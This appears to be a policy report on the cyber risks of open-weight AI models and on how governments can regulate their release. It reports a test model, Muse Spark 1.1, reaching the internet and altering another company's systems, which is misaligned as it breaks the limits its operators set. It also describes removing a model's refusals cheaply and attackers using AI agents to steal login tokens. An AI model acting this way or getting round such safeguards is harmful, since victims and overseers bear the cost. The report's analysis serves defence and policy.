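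In another group of cases, criminals suspected of links to the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. One of the criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Anthropic could reconstruct these operations in detail, cut off the users, improve its safeguards and tell the authorities what it had learned. Z.ai can do none of this when people run GLM-5.3 on their own machines. The Taiwan case shows the difference. Dream had 160 megabytes of the attackers' files, but the public still doesn't know which model they used.

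Detection often came too late for the victims, though. One group had already stolen more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. Anthropic also chose and described the cases itself, and it can't count misuse it didn't notice. A user it bans can continue the attacks with an open-weight model, and the company's figures would still improve.

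The attackers in these cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which it credits to their safeguards. But the cases show that criminals could do serious damage without models that strong. Anthropic considers AI's help across a whole operation, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, a greater risk than its ability to build new attacks. If Anthropic is right, open-weight models may have become useful to criminals well before GLM-5.3, and its release in August is unlikely to have caused a sudden change.

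### Flaws that defenders found and fixed

Mozilla argued in the spring that AI would favour defenders in the long run. It reasoned that attackers benefit when flaws are hard to find, because an attacker can spend months looking for a single flaw while defenders have to find them all. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can fix them all. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in April that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

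Holley's optimism came from the 271 repairs that Mozilla made with the closed Mythos Preview. There is much less evidence of this kind for open-weight models. The clearest case is the unpublished Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 found during Epoch's experiment and Mozilla then fixed. Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2 helped a defender in a different way. Z.ai has reported thousands of flaws that its models found, but these reports protect users only once the software's owners repair the flaws.

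Defenders may well be doing more with open-weight models than outsiders can see. A company that runs GLM-5.3 privately to check its own code has no reason to announce what it fixed, so its use of the model stays hidden, as criminals' use does.

Mozilla's argument also depends on fixes reaching users. It works best for a browser that updates itself every week and worst for the PHP servers that may never get a patch. For those servers, a cheap way to find flaws mainly helps attackers.

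### Testing the warnings of April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, several people predicted what would happen if such a model spread. On 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, argued that the release of GLM-5.3 had tested those predictions. He saw little public evidence that much had changed since. He wrote that even if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger.

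Black October followed, and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe.

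Lambert collected what his opponents had said in April to check whether he had been fair to them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected attackers to learn of previously unknown flaws in almost all software, and wrote "It would be chaos." Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning the most reasonable of the three.

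None of these predictions came with a date or a measure of harm, so both sides can claim that almost any outcome supports them. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were also talking about attackers having Mythos in April, but GLM-5.3 arrived at the end of August, after defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos and other closed models to find and fix flaws. A quiet September is some evidence that the release was tolerable when it came, but only weak evidence that it would have been tolerable in April. It may even mean that the delay worked.

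Black October doesn't show that the warnings about open weights were right either. In its largest event, researchers used a closed model to find a flaw and reported it to the people who could fix it. Lambert reads reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working. He also discounts a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, because that industry has a long history of thefts.

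More specific outcomes would be better evidence.

| Outcome | Which side it would support |
|---|---|
| Investigators trace a long outage of power, water or hospitals to an attack that relied on downloaded weights | Those who gave the April warnings |
| Attacks through the patch gap become common, and attackers' files show that open-weight models built them | Those who gave the April warnings, though more clearly Mowshowitz than Wiblin |
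| Losses and outages rise no faster in the year after the release than before it, even for slowly updated systems | Lambert |
| Attacks increase, but mostly through closed models or stolen accounts | Lambert on open weights, though not on the danger from AI in general |
| The number of catalogued flaws rises | Neither |

A year is a sensible minimum to wait before judging the effects of the release, because organisations often discover break-ins months after they happen. Lambert made the first judgement after less than six weeks.

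### Biological and chemical misuse

Much less is known about misuse in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's September report lists biological misuse among its seven kinds of harm, so some people have at least tried to misuse a closed model this way. No comparable record exists for open-weight models.

The absence of an attack since August is also weak evidence that the release was safe. A hacker can use a new model the day it comes out, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and probably months of laboratory work, and by early December GLM-5.3 had been public for only about 14 weeks. Failed attempts may never be discovered, and if police do find one, they may not learn which model the person used unless they recover the computer.

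In October, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened with AI's help and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may happen.

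Predictions about how an attack will happen are an improvement on "disaster" and "fine" because people can compare them with the facts of a case. But they can be tested only after an attack, so a developer can't use them to judge whether a year without one means that its model is safe. They could still help investigators decide in advance what evidence to preserve, including any model files on a suspect's computer, so that the first serious case doesn't end with the same uncertainty as the attack on Taiwan.

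## What governments can require before and after publication

A government can do more before a developer publishes a model's weights than afterwards. Beforehand, it can demand tests, ask for a delay or forbid the release. Afterwards, it can fine the developer or restrict the companies that host the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The rules of late 2026 take little account of this difference. Several treat publishing weights like any other product launch, and the main American arrangement doesn't cover open-weight models.

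| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does publishing weights trigger a duty? | Yes, but the heavy duties apply only to models with systemic risk | Yes for a new frontier model, less clearly for one already on sale | No |
| What must the developer test or report? | Tests for systemic risks, serious incidents | Its safety framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents | Nothing for open models |
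| Who can block publication? | Nobody beforehand; the European Commission can restrict a model later | Nobody | Nobody, under the framework itself |
| What can officials do once the weights are public? | Fine the developer, order it to withdraw the model | Fine the developer for failing to report | Nothing |
| Does it reach foreign developers? | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | On paper | Only if they volunteer |

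### The EU's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of ordinary general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. It exempts developers that publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that restricts who may use a model does not qualify for the exemption. GLM-5.2's MIT licence would qualify, but Meta's licence would not, because of its clause restricting companies with 700 million users.

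A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft while they are secret.

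A common rule of thumb shows which models this reaches. Training takes about

6 × N × D

calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion active parameters, so it would cross the EU's threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, which would take about 420 trillion. Developers of similar models have reported initial training on tens of trillions of tokens. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably close to the European threshold and far below the Californian one. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a law with the higher threshold could miss the open-weight models that worry evaluators most.

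The EU's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. GLM-5.3's weights came out a few weeks after enforcement began. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the weights had already been published, the developer could do little more than take down its own page.

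The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, including as a download, wherever the company is based. It mostly doesn't cover people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost about $1,200 and used far less computation than that.

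Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to guard their models' weights against theft, except for models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is sensible for each developer, since a thief would gain little. It also means that every strong open-weight release reduces the number of models that signatories have to protect.

### California's SB 53

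California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation but can't stop a release. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws built around the same elements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

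SB 53 doesn't exempt open-weight models, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. But the duty to report applies to new or substantially modified models. If a company sells access to a model for three months and then publishes the same weights, it could argue that the model is neither. The company could then publish the weights, the only irreversible step in a staged release, without a new report.

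The law also requires a developer to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but the developer may never learn of one involving a downloaded copy of its model. California and New York count some incidents only if they cause actual harm, while a federal draft of June 2026 would have counted them without it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 53 isn't limited to American companies, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

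### From monitoring to the order of 12 June

In 2024 the federal government decided to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on technology, recommended three steps: collect evidence about risks and about the difference between open and closed models, compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance, and act if the thresholds were crossed. CAISI's assessments now provide much of the evidence for the first step, but the government has not announced any threshold that would trigger the third.

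The first American export controls on model weights, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, also exempted open models. They covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. *The open weight paradox*, a forum post critical of the rule, quotes its exemption for any model whose weights are already "published" and calls the rule largely symbolic. That seems too harsh a judgment of the exemption, since requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would have achieved very little. The export-control specialist Chris McGuire told the podcast ChinaTalk that the Trump administration isn't enforcing the controls.

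On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The order said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Lawfare reports that officials were concerned about a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for nearly three weeks.

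The letter's legal basis was doubtful. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether this rule covers a hosted model. The letter targeted the models themselves, not particular outputs, and the Commerce Department had previously taken the view that being able to access controlled information doesn't by itself count as its release.

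The order worked because both models ran on machines Anthropic controlled. For a model meant for publication, such an order is therefore most effective during the closed stage.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without any law behind it. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects to doing so in secret and without court review.

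### A framework that leaves out open models

The voluntary framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August covers only closed models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a clause says that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and that the tests behind that decision may be classified. The text was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

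The exclusion may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the industry at the August meeting that they were considering an extension to open-weight models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

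The exclusion could exempt Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 from testing because Meta plans to publish its weights. During a security test, the previous version, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1, reached the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sees no sense in exempting the newer model from the same testing just because Meta has made a separate business decision to publish it.

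This objection is hard to answer because the framework calls for less review of open models, where mistakes last longer. The usual reply is that users can remove an open model's safeguards anyway. That is a good reason to use worst-case fine-tuning tests, but not to skip testing. MacCarthy's own reply, that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, is weaker because a provider has some chance of noticing that and stopping it.

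### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, none of the three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Stage | Who would test models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rewritten by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
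| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Its original text, dated 22 July, defines a substantial modification to include "releasing a model weight" and offering a new fine-tuning service. If the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer has to publish a second report. This would close the gap in California's law, because a company that ran a closed stage would have to report at the start and again when it published the weights. But the company could publish the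 second report at the same moment as the weights, which would leave nobody time to respond.

The July text also limits how far a developer can excuse a model by pointing to earlier ones. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, but only if people can get that information from a source other than an AI model. So a developer couldn't dismiss a dangerous answer because an older open-weight model gives it too. That would help with the problem of small increases in risk adding up from one model to the next. Another clause is less strict. It covers help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", so a developer might claim that an existing open-weight model already makes it available.

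The requirements would also depend on the developer's size. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual outside audit. Assessment by a licensed organisation, at least every six months, would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company that built a dangerous model cheaply could avoid both. The text uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and lets the regulator raise it but not lower it, even though developers will need less computation to reach the same level of danger as training becomes more efficient.

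Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident, such as a loss of control over a model, count even if they cause no harm. The July text also lets members of the public report incidents. This may be the more useful provision for open-weight models, since a hosting company or a victim is more likely than the developer to see what happened.

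The MONITOR Act's approval requirement suits open weights better than any penalty after the fact, because the decision comes while the developer can still comply. OpenAI was already openly supporting licenses for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls. For staged releases, it matters whether one approval would cover everything a developer does with a model. If permission to sell access also allowed the company to publish the weights later, the regulator would not review the step that can't be undone. Under an older Senate bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), deployment explicitly includes an open-source release.

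Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. If developers' liability extended to copies that other people run, it could discourage publication more than any licence, because developers would be responsible for agents they can't monitor, update or switch off. Courts would also have to decide who is responsible when a user has retrained the model.

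The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, anyone will be able to download one that hacks as well as today's best public models long before the government's tests begin.

A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require the companies to build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). No developer can build a switch for copies on other people's machines. The requirement would therefore amount to a ban on publishing if it were applied strictly to published models, and would leave downloaded copies running if it covered only the developer's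 own servers.

### Where export controls can still work

Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the most direct case for using export law selectively. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints, meaning places that the technology or its users still have to pass through. The file itself is no longer a chokepoint, but the way these models are built and run suggests some others.

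| Possible chokepoint | What a government could control | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights not yet published | Transfer or publication without a licence | Models from other countries |
| Advanced chips | Sales to developers and data centres abroad | Chips already sold, and models small enough for one chip |
| Rented computing power | Who can rent many chips at once | Groups that own their machines or rent elsewhere |
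| Access to closed models | Large-scale copying of their answers to train a rival | Copying through many small accounts |

Controls on chips and rented computing do more to limit how many agents someone can run than to stop them from running one. GLM-5.2 can run on four chips, and no export rule will reliably keep that few from a criminal group, though keeping thousands from a large operation is more realistic. Such controls may also slow the training of the next model, although Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite them. Just Security describes Chinese open-weight models as far harder to contain than physical supply chains.

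China may soon have more power over the first chokepoint than the United States does. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it wouldn't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 now in circulation. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

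Under the draft, offering a model abroad through a public interface would remain easy, but publishing its weights would require an official decision first, at least for restricted technologies. This is roughly the opposite of the American framework, which provides for reviews of closed models but not open ones. The ministry says that one aim of the licences is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, but the government could instead use them to keep valuable technology from rivals. A simplified licence may also involve no testing.

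### Whether national rules only move users abroad

The usual objection to these measures is that a national limit hurts law-abiding users and sends everyone else to a foreign model. There seemed to be an example in June. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, promoting it as available to users in any country, and calls this the market's reply. The timing must have been mostly luck, since Z.ai couldn't have trained the model overnight, but a customer who had just lost a closed American model could see the appeal of an open Chinese one. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, says that an American ban on published weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

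The strength of this objection depends on whether an equivalent model is already available. Forbidding an American company to publish a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro would protect almost nobody. But foreign developers might need four to seven months to match a model as strong as the best closed ones, and a ban on publishing it would give defenders that time. The objection is therefore a good argument against broad bans on open weights, but it has little force against reviewing the few models that would be stronger than any whose weights are already public.

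Governments don't need a foreign developer's permission to test a model it has published, and the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 even before its weights came out. Such tests can't stop a release, but defenders can use the results to decide what to prepare for. The institutes could do more if developers gave them access earlier and without the hosting limits that left the Kimi K3 assessment incomplete.

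Governments could restrict foreign models by regulating the companies that host them, without having to regulate the foreign developers. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He would ban models that fail a safety assessment and accept that some copies would survive underground. He compares this to gun laws, which work even though some criminals stay armed. The comparison makes the ban look more effective than it would be, because one surviving copy of a model, unlike a gun, can be duplicated for everyone who wants it.

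A government could require large hosts to verify customers who run many agents, watch for attacks in progress, and keep records that investigators can later obtain with a court order. This would be more useful than having hosts delete files. Epoch AI's researchers used hosted copies of GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox, and no host intervened. The records could show which model an attacker used. Strict filters at hosting companies could also hinder defenders, by blocking investigations like Hugging Face's for anyone without suitable machines. Giving vetted security teams access would reduce this problem. Attackers could move to their own hardware or to hosts abroad, but they would lose some convenience and scale.

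Only international agreement deals with the developers themselves. MacCarthy thinks cooperation with China is feasible on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and notes that American and Chinese police already work together against online scam centres. He would require safety tests for any model, open or closed, sold in the United States, which would give Chinese companies a reason to take part. This leverage is limited because a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from American users. It would probably care more about its paid interface.

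An agreement to test models before publishing them would be easier to check than most arms control agreements, because any government can download the published weights and run its own tests. But a government would discover a violation only after the weights were out, so the two sides would have to share results, or let each other's institutes test models, during the closed stage. The two-week closed stage for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would have been long enough for a preliminary test, but not to settle a dispute about the results.
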